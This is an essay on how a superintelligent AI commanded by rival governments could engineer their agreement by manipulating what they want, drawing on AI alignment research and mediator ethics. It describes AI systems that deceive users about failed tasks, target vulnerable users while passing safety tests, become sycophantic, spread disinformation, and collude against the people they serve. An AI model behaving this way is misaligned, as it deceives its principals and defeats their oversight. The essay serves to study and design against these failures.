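# Engineered agreement: how a superintelligent servant could end its commanders' disputes by changing what they want

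## How a servant could end a dispute by changing the people who command it

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Much AI safety research is about how to keep such a system obedient to one person or one close-knit group. Even if researchers solve that problem, another arises when several people, companies or governments give conflicting orders to the same system, their shared servant. The servant can end the conflict by finding terms that all its commanders accept. It can also use persuasion, manipulation or selective information to change what the commanders want until they agree. Either way, the servant carries out an order that every commander consents to, so an outsider would have difficulty telling which of the two happened.

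The technical literature calls a commander a "principal". In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) studied an agent that acts for two or more principals, who might be individuals, companies or states. They worked out how much weight the agent should give each principal over time when the principals hold different beliefs. Their mathematics takes the principals' aims and starting beliefs as given, and a footnote says it is enough to assume a "persistent disagreement" that the agent cannot mediate. The model does not cover an agent that can mediate and, in doing so, change those aims and beliefs.

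Rivals have a strong reason to agree on joint command of an AI. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) describes two nations, allies or adversaries, deciding whether to deploy one extremely powerful AI together. If they cannot agree on what it should do, each uses its own AI instead and the two AIs compete. But commanders who share an AI still have a reason to disagree. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) points out that no shared machine can give everyone exactly what they want, because different people want different things.

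The simplest protection for each commander is a veto rule, under which the servant acts only if all of them consent. Some current proposals come close. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, sketches a coalition of nine founding countries that would eventually build superintelligence. Major decisions, including what the system should aim at and when to deploy it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to block any major decision but not to pass one alone. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of a draft treaty against the premature creation of superintelligence goes further. Its executive council, initially the United States and China, would decide by unanimous consensus, which gives each member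 a veto, though the council would police a ban rather than command a servant.

### A dispute over cooling the planet

Two governments, A and B, command one servant under a veto rule. A orders it to cool the planet, say by spreading reflective particles high in the atmosphere, and B orders it not to. A would gain 10 from the project and B would lose 4, in a unit that one government can pay to the other, such as billions of dollars a year. Without the project, both stay at 0. The project would produce a net gain of 6, but B has no reason to accept a loss, so it vetoes the project and the servant does nothing.

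B's loss needs a little more detail. Suppose B would gain 1 from cooler summers and sees a 50% chance of a drought that would cost it 10. Its expected result is 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4. The dispute could then end in any of these ways:

| Route | What happens | Result for A | Result for B, as B sees it | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | A pays B 7 for its consent | +3 | +3 | Acceptable |
| New option | The servant designs a gentler project that spares B's rain | +8 | +1 | Acceptable |
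| New facts | Better forecasts, open to both sides, put the chance of drought at 5% | +10 | +0.5 | Acceptable |
| Reflection | B thinks again about how bad a drought would be and settles on a cost of 1 | +10 | +0.5 | Acceptable if B leads it, contested if the servant does |
| Selective disclosure | B hears only the true findings that make drought look unlikely, and comes to believe in 5% | +10 | +0.5 | Contested |
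| Manipulation | The servant plays on B's fears and loyalties until a drought seems to B to cost only 1 | +10 | +0.5 | Unacceptable |

Four of the six routes change how much B values the project from −4 to +0.5. An observer who knows only B's new value and that B has consented cannot tell whether B learned something, reconsidered something, heard only some of the facts, or was manipulated.

Trade is the clearest case, because any payment above 4 and below 10 leaves both governments better off by their own standards without changing what either believes or wants. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) extends the idea to disputes about values. If Annie cares about recycling and Bob about litter, Bob can start recycling in return for Annie no longer littering. The essay also warns that threats can look like trades. If A threatened to inflict a loss of 6 on B unless B consented, B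 would accept its loss of 4 and sign, but unlike in a trade, B would have been better off if A had never negotiated with it.

Mary Parker Follett's *Constructive Conflict* (1925) gives the classic example of settling a dispute by finding a new option. In a small room in the Harvard library, another reader wanted the window open and Follett wanted it shut. They opened a window in the empty room next door. Neither gave anything up, because the other reader had wanted air and Follett had wanted to avoid the north wind. She called this integration, and contrasted it with domination, where one side wins, and compromise, where each side loses a little and the quarrel tends to come back. Her first rule for reaching integration was that both sides should say openly what they want and why, since people often demand something other than what they need.

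AI systems already do some of this work. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), AI mediators suggested trade-offs significantly more often than human mediators did. Sellers' emotions also became less intense after the mediator stepped in, which could help them think or lead them to drop a fair grievance. Suggesting trades is hard to separate from changing emotions, because one message can propose a trade and soothe the person who receives it. The AI's messages did about three jobs each on average (3.12 of the study's categories, against 1.07 for humans).

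Facts settle more disputes than one might expect, because people who seem to disagree about right and wrong often disagree about consequences. Forethought makes this point about the argument over legalising euthanasia. If B's objection rests on a forecast, a better forecast is a good reason to drop the objection. But the facts have to be true, and B has to be able to check them, which is hard when the servant understands the climate far better than B's scientists do.

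Reflection is harder to judge. According to the essay, careful thought is unlikely to bring people to the same place, even with superintelligent advice, because they start from different intuitions and differ over which arguments should count and how far they are willing to move from their present views. B could reflect honestly and end up minding the drought more. If the servant chooses the arguments and their order, it may be able to pick a line of thought that ends in consent. Sincere reflection and manipulation both leave B at −4 when measured by its original aims (what B wanted before the servant began its work), and a rule that condemned every departure from those aims would also condemn changing one's mind.

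Selective disclosure means choosing which true facts each party hears in order to steer the decision. It is contested because some selection is unavoidable and some is useful. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) suggests letting the people who govern an AI share information with it privately, so that nobody is penalized for revealing a bias or a confusion. A servant that keeps such confidences has to withhold true facts from the other side. Selection can also be unintentional. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites work by Zhu and colleagues (2025) in which AI-written summaries systematically underrepresented minority views. A servant that shows B only the reassuring evidence, because it is reassuring, has neither excuse. B then expects to gain 0.5, although on the full evidence it should still expect to lose 4.

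That leaves manipulation, which is influence that bypasses or subverts a person's reasoning, though definitions differ in detail. Engineered consent is agreement that comes from changing the parties' beliefs or wants in ways that undermine their own judgement. A legitimate resolution is one the parties reach through their own informed and uncoerced judgement. The older phrase comes from the public relations adviser Edward Bernays, who used it in *The Engineering of Consent* (1947) to mean the scientific planning of campaigns to win public support, and defended it as "the very essence of the democratic process". His meaning was wider than the one used here because it also included honest campaigning and education.

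### How an obedient servant comes to do this

Engineered consent can come about even when a servant does what it is told, in at least three ways. Stories about AI-brokered deals usually feature treacherous machines instead. In the AI Futures Project's scenario AI 2027, American and Chinese superintelligences propose that both countries replace them with a jointly designed successor, supposedly built to want both nations to flourish. The deal is really a compromise between the two machines at the expense of the people they serve.

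The developers may reward the servant when its commanders are satisfied. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for junk food. Its developers have trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about health works better than nagging. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it. A servant with the same training has an influence incentive, which is a reason to make its commanders easier to satisfy, for example by changing B so that it no longer minds drought.

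A and B, tired of deadlock, may also jointly order the servant to "get us to agree" without saying how. If the servant looks for the method that takes the least effort, it may find that shifting B's estimate by a little over 4 is easier than shifting A's by 10 or designing a new project. It would then put pressure on whichever commander objects less strongly.

The degree of agreement is also a poor measure of what the commanders would want from such an order. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, had groups of humans and AI agents play a game in which randomly paired players described the same abstract shape and settled on shared wording over 40 rounds. On the researchers' scale of agreement, all-human groups scored 0.695. Groups in which one player in eight was an AI scored about 8% higher, and groups that were three-quarters AI scored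 0.725. With few agents, agreement formed around the humans' descriptions, but with many, the shared concepts came entirely from the agents. Nobody in the game had interests at stake, and describing a shape is very different from negotiating over a climate, but the score alone did not show whose ideas the group had adopted.

The third possibility is that one commander orders the servant to change what the other wants. A has a clear motive to do this, since it would have to give up more than 4 in any trade, leaving it with less than 6, but would keep the full 10 if B came to accept the project. B has a weaker motive because its veto already protects it, but it could order the servant to persuade A to give up nearer 10 than 4. The veto rule may not stop either order, because if it covers only the project, the servant doesn't need B's consent to talk to B.

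The servant would not need exotic powers to carry out such an order. AI 2027 avoids assuming that a superintelligence can talk anyone into anything; its machines get their way by lobbying very well, slanting their advice and doing small favours. A modest form of the opportunity already exists. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes an AI system for the preparatory stage of mediation that can meet all the negotiators at once, each in a private session. Its developers tried it on a quarrel between roommates. If the servant mediated between governments in the same way, neither A nor B would hear what it told the other.

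### Why obedience does not rule it out

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) divide control over an AI system into two requirements: the system must follow the human's instructions, and it must not inappropriately influence them. Their running example is a chatbot whose training rewards it for keeping people talking. It could ignore a request to stop. It could also, without disobeying anyone, steer the conversation so that the request never comes.

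Their formal definition of obedience has the same gap:

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

H = 0 means that the human asks the system to shut down, and S = 0 means that it shuts down. The "do" means that the analyst sets the request directly and ignores whatever would normally have caused it. Under this condition, the system is certain to shut down if the human asks. But the condition doesn't limit what the system does to make the request more or less likely. If we replace the request with B's refusal, and shutdown with the absence of the project, the condition describes a servant that respects B's veto perfectly.

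Such a servant could leave the sky alone when B refuses in March, spend the summer changing what B wants, and begin work on the sky when B consents in September. Because it obeyed B both times, a complete log of orders and actions would contain no violation. If asked in October, B might say it was content, and some would take that as proof that nobody was wronged.

Requiring more than obedience can limit a system's influence over people without ruling out manipulation. Carey and Everitt define a condition that also requires the human to ask for shutdown whenever continuing looks worse than stopping, and requires that shutting down never leave the human worse off than a neutral baseline. They prove that a system meeting it benefits the human, or at least does no harm on average. But they acknowledge that the system could still influence the human's mood, preferences or instructions about other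 things if it did enough good to compensate. For example, it might cure cancer but manipulate people into giving it more computing power along the way. An earlier definition by Soares and colleagues (2015), which they quote, separately requires a system to accept correction and not to manipulate its programmers.

To judge whether B's consent is legitimate, then, an investigator has to look behind the orders, and can do so in this sequence:

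1. What does the servant's training reward, and would changing a commander earn it more?
2. What rules bind the servant while it mediates?
3. Could a trade or a new option explain the agreement, with each commander's aims unchanged?
4. What did the servant tell each commander, and what did it leave out?
5. How did it persuade each of them?
6. If a commander's values changed, are the new values that commander's own?
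7. Does the agreement survive testing afterwards?

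## What the servant gains by changing its commanders

An ordinary scoring rule can create an influence incentive. Suppose the servant earns one point per period for each satisfied commander. While the dispute over the sky continues, only B is satisfied, so the servant earns 1 point per period. If it instead spends the first period changing what B wants, it earns nothing in that period and 2 points in each period after B agrees with A. Over T periods, leaving the dispute alone earns T points and converting B earns 2(T − 1). Converting B earns more whenever T is greater than 2; over ten periods, it earns 18 points rather than 10.

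The servant can raise its expected score by attempting conversion even when the attempt will probably fail. If conversion works with probability p, and the servant goes back to 1 point a period when it fails, the expected score is (T − 1)(1 + p). This is greater than T whenever p is above 1/(T − 1). In a job of 11 periods, a success rate just over 10% is enough, and in a job of 101 periods, just over 1%.

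The rule does not favour manipulation as such, since a trade in which A pays B 7 also satisfies both governments and earns the servant 2 points a period. But if the trade takes three periods to negotiate, and the servant earns the usual 1 point a period while the dispute continues, conversion finishes one point ahead. A servant that maximises its score will then convert B.

Everitt and colleagues (2021) give a general test for such incentives, which Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) restate in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. The test uses a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects. If the arrows lead from the servant's action to B's wants and from there to the servant's score, the set-up allows an "instrumental control incentive", a reason to control B's wants in order to raise the score. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) explains the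 idea with a thought experiment: if the agent could choose its effect on one thing separately from all its other effects, would the choice matter? For the servant it would, because a more agreeable B adds a point a period to its score. The arrows show only that an incentive is possible, since over two periods the same path exists but conversion gains nothing.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

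Carroll and colleagues built a general model of this. The standard model of an AI system's decisions lists the possible states of the world, the available actions, how each action changes the world, and one fixed reward function that scores every step. They added a list of "cognitive states" a person could be in, covering preferences, beliefs and moods, and gave each one its own reward function. An action can then change the person as well as the world, and two versions of the same person can score the same step differently.

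In the paper's main example, an AI system decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy content. Showing it turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing for a step turns him back.

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he started | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the system's reward at each step is whatever Bob feels at that step. Over H steps, leaving him alone earns 10H. Showing him conspiracy content every time earns −100 at the first step and 100 at each later one, totaling 100H − 200. Over two steps, leaving him alone earns more, 20 to 0. Over three, showing him the content earns more, 100 to 30. The gap keeps growing with more steps because Bob's original objection, though fully counted, lowers the reward only at the first step.

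Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases where a person has two possible cognitive states and the change is permanent. If the person's long-run average reward is higher after the change than the system could achieve without it, every reward-maximising plan over a long enough period includes the change.

The obvious repair is to judge everything by the wants Bob had at the start, which protects Bob as he was when the system first met him. If he was already a conspiracy theorist then, the system will keep showing him the content, and if he happens to drift away from those beliefs, the best-scoring plan is to pull him back. Periodically asking Bob again may not help, since a Bob whom the system has kept in that state will ask to stay in it.

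Judging a system by a person's original wants can even reward it for changing that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. A system rewarded for satisfying his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there even though he is miserable.

A servant that froze B's aims in March would also freeze B's beliefs, because cognitive states include beliefs. It would keep judging the project by B's estimate of a 50% chance of drought, so no forecast could make the project count as worthwhile for B.

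Carroll and colleagues compare eight candidate objectives, and all of them have flaws:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Pays for changing people early and collecting afterwards, as with Bob |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections, so converting Bob pays even over a single step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Locks in mistakes and may make the later person miserable |
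| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided the system leaves their development exactly as it would have been | So cautious that doing nothing is often the only option left |
| Myopic reward | The person now, about the next step only | Favours quick tricks such as clickbait and makes the system less capable |
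| Privileged reward | One version of the person that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose the version, and the system may still steer the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every version that the person could become | Often permits nothing but inaction, as with Bob |

Under ParetoUD, the last of these, a plan qualifies if every version of the person likes it at least as much as the system doing nothing. The system must pick a qualifying plan such that no other plan is better for one version without being worse for another.

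ParetoUD suits the climate dispute better than it suits Bob, because governments can pay each other. It forbids going ahead without payment, since the original B would lose 4. If A pays 7, the original B gains 3, a B that has come to believe in a 5% drought risk gains 7.5, and A gains 3, so the plan passes. But the rule gives a veto to every version of B that the servant could bring about, so it allows a more persuasive servant to do less. A superintelligent persuader might be able to produce a B that would refuse the project at any price, and the rule would then forbid the trade as well.

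A better formula may not settle the matter. Carroll and colleagues give the same numbers to a second story, in which Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana rates the nudge at −100, and the energised Diana it produces rates it at +100. Many people would approve of the nudge and condemn what happened to Bob, but a formula that uses only the payoffs cannot distinguish the two cases.

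### When the servant has to find out what its commanders want

In Bob's case the system already knows how each version of Bob would score every step. A real servant would have to learn this by asking and watching. If its score depends on what it learns, it can gain by steering the answers. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) works out when this is possible. Its example is a child who chooses a career by asking a parent. The first answer, "banker" or "doctor", permanently becomes the child's goal. Banking is easier to succeed at, so the child gets a reward of 10 if the goal is banking and only 1 if it is medicine.

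Whether the child can cheat depends on what the parents would say:

- **Riggable.** The child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor". By choosing whom to ask, it chooses its own goal, and it asks its mother.
- **Unriggable.** Each parent's answer is as good as an independent coin toss. The odds are 50–50 whomever the child asks, so it cannot tilt the outcome on average. But when the parents would have disagreed, its choice of parent still decides the goal.
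- **Uninfluenceable.** The parents are certain to agree, and the child doesn't know on what. Asking either one just reveals a fact that was settled beforehand.

Formally, a learning process is unriggable if the following sum is the same for every policy π:

Σₕ P(h | π) · e(h)

A policy is the agent's way of choosing actions, h is a complete history of what it did and saw, and e(h) is the average of the goals it might end up with after that history, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if the sum of e(h) over all histories, weighted by each history's probability under the policy, is the same for every policy. The same must hold from any point partway through. If the child knows that its parents disagree, asking its mother makes the sum "banker" and asking its father makes it "doctor", so the process is riggable. With the coin tosses, both policies give half of each.

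An uninfluenceable process meets a stricter condition:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

Here R is a goal and μ is a possible world. Each world fixes the probability of each goal in advance, and the history matters only as evidence about which world the agent is in.

The stricter condition matters because an agent can abuse a process that is merely unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess-playing agent that is supposed to win with whichever colour a coin toss gives it. Before the toss, it can swap its goal so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Swapping leaves the odds of each goal at 50–50, so the sum doesn't change. The agent swaps anyway because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

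Riggable learning can lead to worse mistakes. If the child loses 1 point for asking the mother, whatever its goal, it still asks her, because it would score 9 rather than 1. In a small simulation where both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned never to ask. Because it hadn't asked, it gave the banker goal half weight and went for the money, earning an apparent score of 4.9. Its score on the doctor goal, which its parents would have given it, was −0.1. A servant with the same flaw might avoid asking B a question because it expects B to say no.

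Uninfluenceable learning would not let a servant with two commanders steer which aims it adopts. If the servant adopts the aims of whichever government it consults, it is in the child's position and will consult A when the project earns more. A veto rule prevents this by requiring the servant to ask both governments. But the servant still chooses when to ask B and what to tell B first, and if a summer of conversations makes B more likely to agree in September, the process is riggable.

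Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable by aiming it at a counterfactual. Someone could tell an agent to maximise whatever reward people would have written in an envelope an hour from now if they had never turned the agent on. The agent can put its own note in the envelope, but the note is not evidence of what people would otherwise have written. For the servant, the equivalent target is what B would have said in September if the servant had stayed switched off all summer. The servant could still offer trades and new options, because B doesn't need different aims to accept 7 or a gentler project.

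The drawback is that B can hardly correct the servant. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so people must settle the important things rigorously beforehand. For A and B, those would include who speaks for each government, what counts as consent, and how to combine conflicting answers. The servant would also have to disregard honest changes of mind it had helped cause. If it published a sound forecast that led B to drop its objection, the counterfactual B, which never saw the forecast, would still object.

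If B's dislike of drought were frozen but its beliefs could change, the servant could still gain by giving B false beliefs, as Carroll and colleagues point out. They suggest scoring outcomes by what a person would think of them with correct beliefs. In a dispute about the climate, somebody would then have to decide which beliefs are correct, and B may not accept that the servant should be the one to decide.

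The commanders can cheat too. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) discusses how some people whose feedback trains an AI system gain by misreporting their preferences when they understand how the training combines that feedback. A could overstate how badly it needs a cooler planet, and B could overstate its fear of drought. Making the process uninfluenceable by the servant would not prevent this.

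### Do trained systems act on the incentive?

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Simulated users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. In another, it learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence in users who wanted encouragement.

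The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated therapy users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from background details and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) showed no difference from the original model. This is a bad sign for shared command, because a servant would know its few commanders far better than a chatbot knows its users. The researchers say paid raters are harder to target because the model usually knows nothing about them.

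Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but made the model look better on the tests. Using a second model to screen out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking task it stopped the model from lying, but the model learned to talk users out of their trips instead. When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. An investigator who reads the servant's notes on B might find similar appeals to B's well-being.

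These experiments had no real users, and the conversations were one or two exchanges long. Williams and colleagues tried up to ten exchanges, but the training became unstable. They also designed the simulated feedback to give harmful replies higher ratings, so the results show what a model learns from exploitable ratings but not how many real people rate that way.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and found that it had begun to flatter people, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment that several changes combined to cause this, though each had looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which helped weaken the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Before launch, some expert testers felt the model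 was slightly off, but the users who tried it liked it. OpenAI released it, then began withdrawing it within days. The company had relied partly on user satisfaction both to train the model and to check the result, so the check was weakest where the training had gone wrong. Asking B in October whether it is content also has this weakness.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed a focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The analysis by Carroll and colleagues suggests that this only partly solves the problem. A longer view discourages tricks that people come to resent, such as clickbait, but it also gives the system more time to carry out slow changes and benefit from them. For example, Bob is safe from a system that looks two steps ahead, but not from one that looks three steps ahead.

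El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over audiences. Each model wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. A simulated audience of 20 characters chose between pairs of these texts, and training reinforced the winners. The models mostly became more persuasive and less honest, even though they were instructed to stay truthful. With one training method, the share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%.

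Success and dishonesty were less closely linked than they appear from the headline figures. With another method, Qwen's sales pitches hardly won any more often, but the share with false claims rose from 0.91% to 1.43%. Llama's posts won more often while containing less disinformation. El and Zou also showed pairs of Llama's product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56%). That model's false claims had risen only from 2.28% to 2.60%, so the human test confirms that the training made it more persuasive but is weaker evidence on whether it won by deceiving.

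*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which a bias in people's ratings carries through the learned reward into the trained model's behaviour. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way of training on such ratings. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes how RLHF can also strengthen a model's existing bias, such as a habit of promoting a brand or a political line. If the biased answers also tend to be better, training that rewards quality rewards the bias too. This can happen without anyone corrupting the data and without the model being aware of its training. A servant that happened to write its best proposals when they favoured A could become steadily more partial to A, even if both governments rated its proposals in good faith.

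*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) tested recent frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.7, in six tasks and compared two kinds of incentive. Sentences in the instructions such as "you are graded on accuracy" had no visible effect, but incentives built into a task's payoffs, such as an expected penalty deducted from the score in a bargaining game, changed behaviour. Anyone looking for an influence incentive should therefore focus more on what raised or lowered the servant's score than on its instructions about grading.

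Williams and colleagues, OpenAI, and El and Zou studied systems that pleased one user or audience at a time. None trained a mediator on the satisfaction of two parties in conflict, although Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, an existing mediator, chooses its wording by predicting how strongly participants will endorse it. Each party might notice if the servant pushed the other too far, but the servant could still focus on the party whose wants were easier to change.

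### Taking the incentive away

Designers could try to cut the path that runs from the servant's action through B's wants to the score. Farquhar and colleagues call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what it ought to look like and easy to do harm by deliberately steering it. Their example is a person's political beliefs. A "path-specific objective" gives a system credit only for effects that do not pass through the delicate part. The designers choose a default action ā, estimate how the delicate part Z would have developed under it, and score every other action a as if Z had developed that way:

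score of a = U(a, Z under ā)

In place of the real B, the invented scoring rule counts the default B, the one that would have existed if the servant had left B's wants alone. Suppose the servant converts the real B and goes ahead with the project. A is satisfied but the default B is not, so the servant earns nothing in the first period and 1 point in each later period, or T − 1 in all. This is one point less than the T it gets for leaving the dispute alone. A trade still earns 2 points a period, because the default B is willing to take 7.

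Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective is scored as if the person were still on the path, so it goes the long way. If the person has ended up in the river for some other reason, even through the agent's own random blunder, this agent takes the short path.

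They consider that flexibility desirable in many cases, but it creates a problem for a mediator. Suppose the servant resets its default at every step to B's current wants, which is the simplest of the three ways they suggest of estimating Z. If a clumsy briefing accidentally softens B's position, the servant will treat the softer position as B's real one from then on.

A second experiment shows that users' tastes can change even when a system has no incentive to change them. In a simulated recommender system, users clicked on articles and became more interested in whatever topics they saw. Path-specific objectives slowed this drift without meaningfully harming accuracy, but didn't stop it. Some drift occurred even when recommendations were completely random.

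For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that it rarely comes to harm when nobody is trying to change it. They admit that stability is hard to prove. A system with no incentive to radicalise anybody can still do so if the content that interests someone most also happens to radicalise them. A government's view of its own climate may be fairly stable under ordinary diplomacy, but it is much harder to believe that it would be after a year of private sessions with a superintelligence. So an investigator who finds that the servant's score never depended on changing B can rule out one motive for changing B, but B may still have changed.

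The method also needs a reliable estimate of the B that would have existed. Experiments cannot in general reveal this, except for effects over a single step, so the designers have to rely on further assumptions or a good simulation. For the servant, the simulation would have to cover a government and its politics over months or years, and A and B might well disagree about the result. Farquhar and colleagues show that several older proposals, including frozen preferences and the counterfactual target of Armstrong and colleagues, amount to the same method with different ways of estimating Z. These proposals all depend on stability too.

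Kanwal and Tran (2026) object to the starting point in *Constructive Alignment*. Drawing on decades of psychology and economics, they argue that people build their preferences as they interact with others, with tools and with whoever asks them what they want. In a classic experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, people were more willing to choose a medical treatment when told its survival rate than when told its death rate, though the odds were identical. On this view, there may be no single answer to what B would have wanted without the servant, because B's answer would have depended on who asked and how.

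Kanwal and Tran propose that designers govern how preferences develop instead of trying to keep AI systems out of the process. They say, for instance, that people's values should stay coherent, rest on good information, and be ones they endorse on reflection, and that manipulation should be limited. A servant could then help B think about drought, which most of the other proposals forbid or ignore. But somebody has to set the limits and decide what counts as good development. If A helps decide that for B, A gains a say in what B comes to want, so B has good reason to refuse.

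## Rules for a servant that mediates

Like the servant, human mediators bring people with conflicting aims to an agreement while controlling much of what each side hears. They have argued for decades about how much they may influence the parties.

### What happens in a private session

A mediator cannot impose a settlement. The mediator may bring the parties together in one room, or put them in separate rooms and meet each privately in turn. Best (2026), in *Thoughts on 2005 Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators*, objects that separate rooms have become the default, so the parties may never meet or hear each other's views first-hand. Best would keep private sessions for cases that involve safety, unequal power or strong emotion, and thinks they spread largely because they are comfortable for mediators, many of whom have a legal background and are used to controlling the flow of information.

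A party may admit in private what it would settle for. Suppose A tells the servant that it would pay B almost 10 for its consent to the cooling project, and B says that it would take anything above 4. Only the servant now knows that any price between 4 and 10 would suit both. It may not repeat either figure, but any price it suggests will influence the outcome. At a price of 5, A gains 5 and B gains 1, while at 9 the gains are reversed. Neither government could tell why the servant had picked the price it did.

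In *Defining the Ethical Limits of Acceptable Deception in Mediation*, Cooley (2004), a former US magistrate who became a mediator, compares the mediator to a chief information officer with nearly total control over which non-confidential facts come out, and when. He adds that a party rarely knows whether the other side has told the mediator anything in confidence, or how much such information has influenced what the mediator says next.

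Mediators also change messages as they carry them between rooms. James Coben, a law professor and mediator, described the usual methods in a 2000 essay reprinted in *Mediation Manipulation* (EDNY ADR Department and Columbia Law School, 2019). In one, a worker demands $100,000, and the mediator tells the employer that the worker wants substantial compensation. Early in the day, the mediator exaggerates how well things are going so that nobody gives up. When a deal is close, the mediator warns of stalemate to get the last concession. Coben takes two bolder ploys from Cooley's work. In the first, the mediator passes on a demand that nobody made, in order to drop it later and close the deal. In the second, the mediator lets a party believe that its proposal has reached the other side when it hasn't.

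### What the mediators' codes forbid

The main US code for mediators is the *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), from the American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association and the Association for Conflict Resolution. Its first principle is self-determination, meaning that the parties make "free and informed choices as to process and outcome". A mediator may not undermine this to raise a settlement rate or earn a larger fee. Mediators must be impartial, and must withdraw if they cannot be. They may not pass on, even indirectly, what a party tells them in private session unless that party agrees. They may not knowingly misrepresent a material fact or circumstance.

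The code also advises mediators not to accept a fee that depends on the result. An AI system that earns a point for each satisfied commander is also rewarded according to the result.

The 2005 text is still current, though Mediation Magazine's *Mediation Standards of Conduct* reports that a joint committee of the original drafting organisations is assessing it. The text has no legal force unless a court or regulator adopts it. Some states have their own codes, which can also be weak. Nobody may use California's rules for court-connected mediators to challenge a mediated settlement, so breaking those rules does not in itself undo the agreement.

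The phrase "knowingly misrepresent a material fact" doesn't settle whether bluffing is allowed. Lawyers who negotiate for a client may understate how much the client would pay, because everyone expects it. In October 2025 the American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 518* barred lawyers who mediate from doing the same. It was the association's first opinion to apply the professional rules directly to lawyers in that role, according to JAMS's *Truth, Confidentiality and the Case for Mediation*. The association's ethics committee reasoned that people discount what an opponent tells them but have no reason to distrust a neutral mediator. In a 2006 footnote, the same committee had taken the opposite view, saying that the rule on dishonesty should not require more truthfulness from a mediator than from an advocate.

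Under the new opinion, a lawyer who mediates may not say "this is the best offer the opposing party will make" when the lawyer knows that is false. The mediator may pass on one side's doubtful claim but must not vouch for a claim the mediator knows is false. The mediator also may not tell a party that a settlement is in its best interest, but may give truthful information that makes this obvious.

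The American Arbitration Association's *How to Avoid Common Ethical Mistakes as a Neutral or an Advocate* reads the opinion as condemning concealment as well as exaggeration. That reading may be too broad, because the opinion's examples all concern things a mediator says, and a mediator who keeps confidences must conceal a lot. The opinion also doesn't bind mediators who are not lawyers.

### How much deception is part of the job

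Cooley thinks anyone who would ban all deception misunderstands what mediators do. In his first article on the subject, *Mediation Magic* (1997), he calls "consensual deception" the essence of mediation by private session. Both sides know the mediator is keeping secrets, and they agree to it because they want a settlement. The parties also bluff. A man who swears he will take no less than $50,000 may happily settle for $37,500, and it is hard to say when his first statement became false.

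Cooley wants any rule on truthfulness to pass four tests:

- It fits the nature and purpose of mediation.
- It doesn't seriously hamper the means that mediators use to settle disputes.
- It is comprehensible, reasonable and fair.
- Everyone it covers can comply with it in every situation.

If a rule fails these tests, he expects people to ignore it or go to court instead of mediating. He also wants the rule to leave room for what the mediator Robert Benjamin calls a "noble lie", which shifts the thinking of people stuck in a conflict and helps them cooperate.

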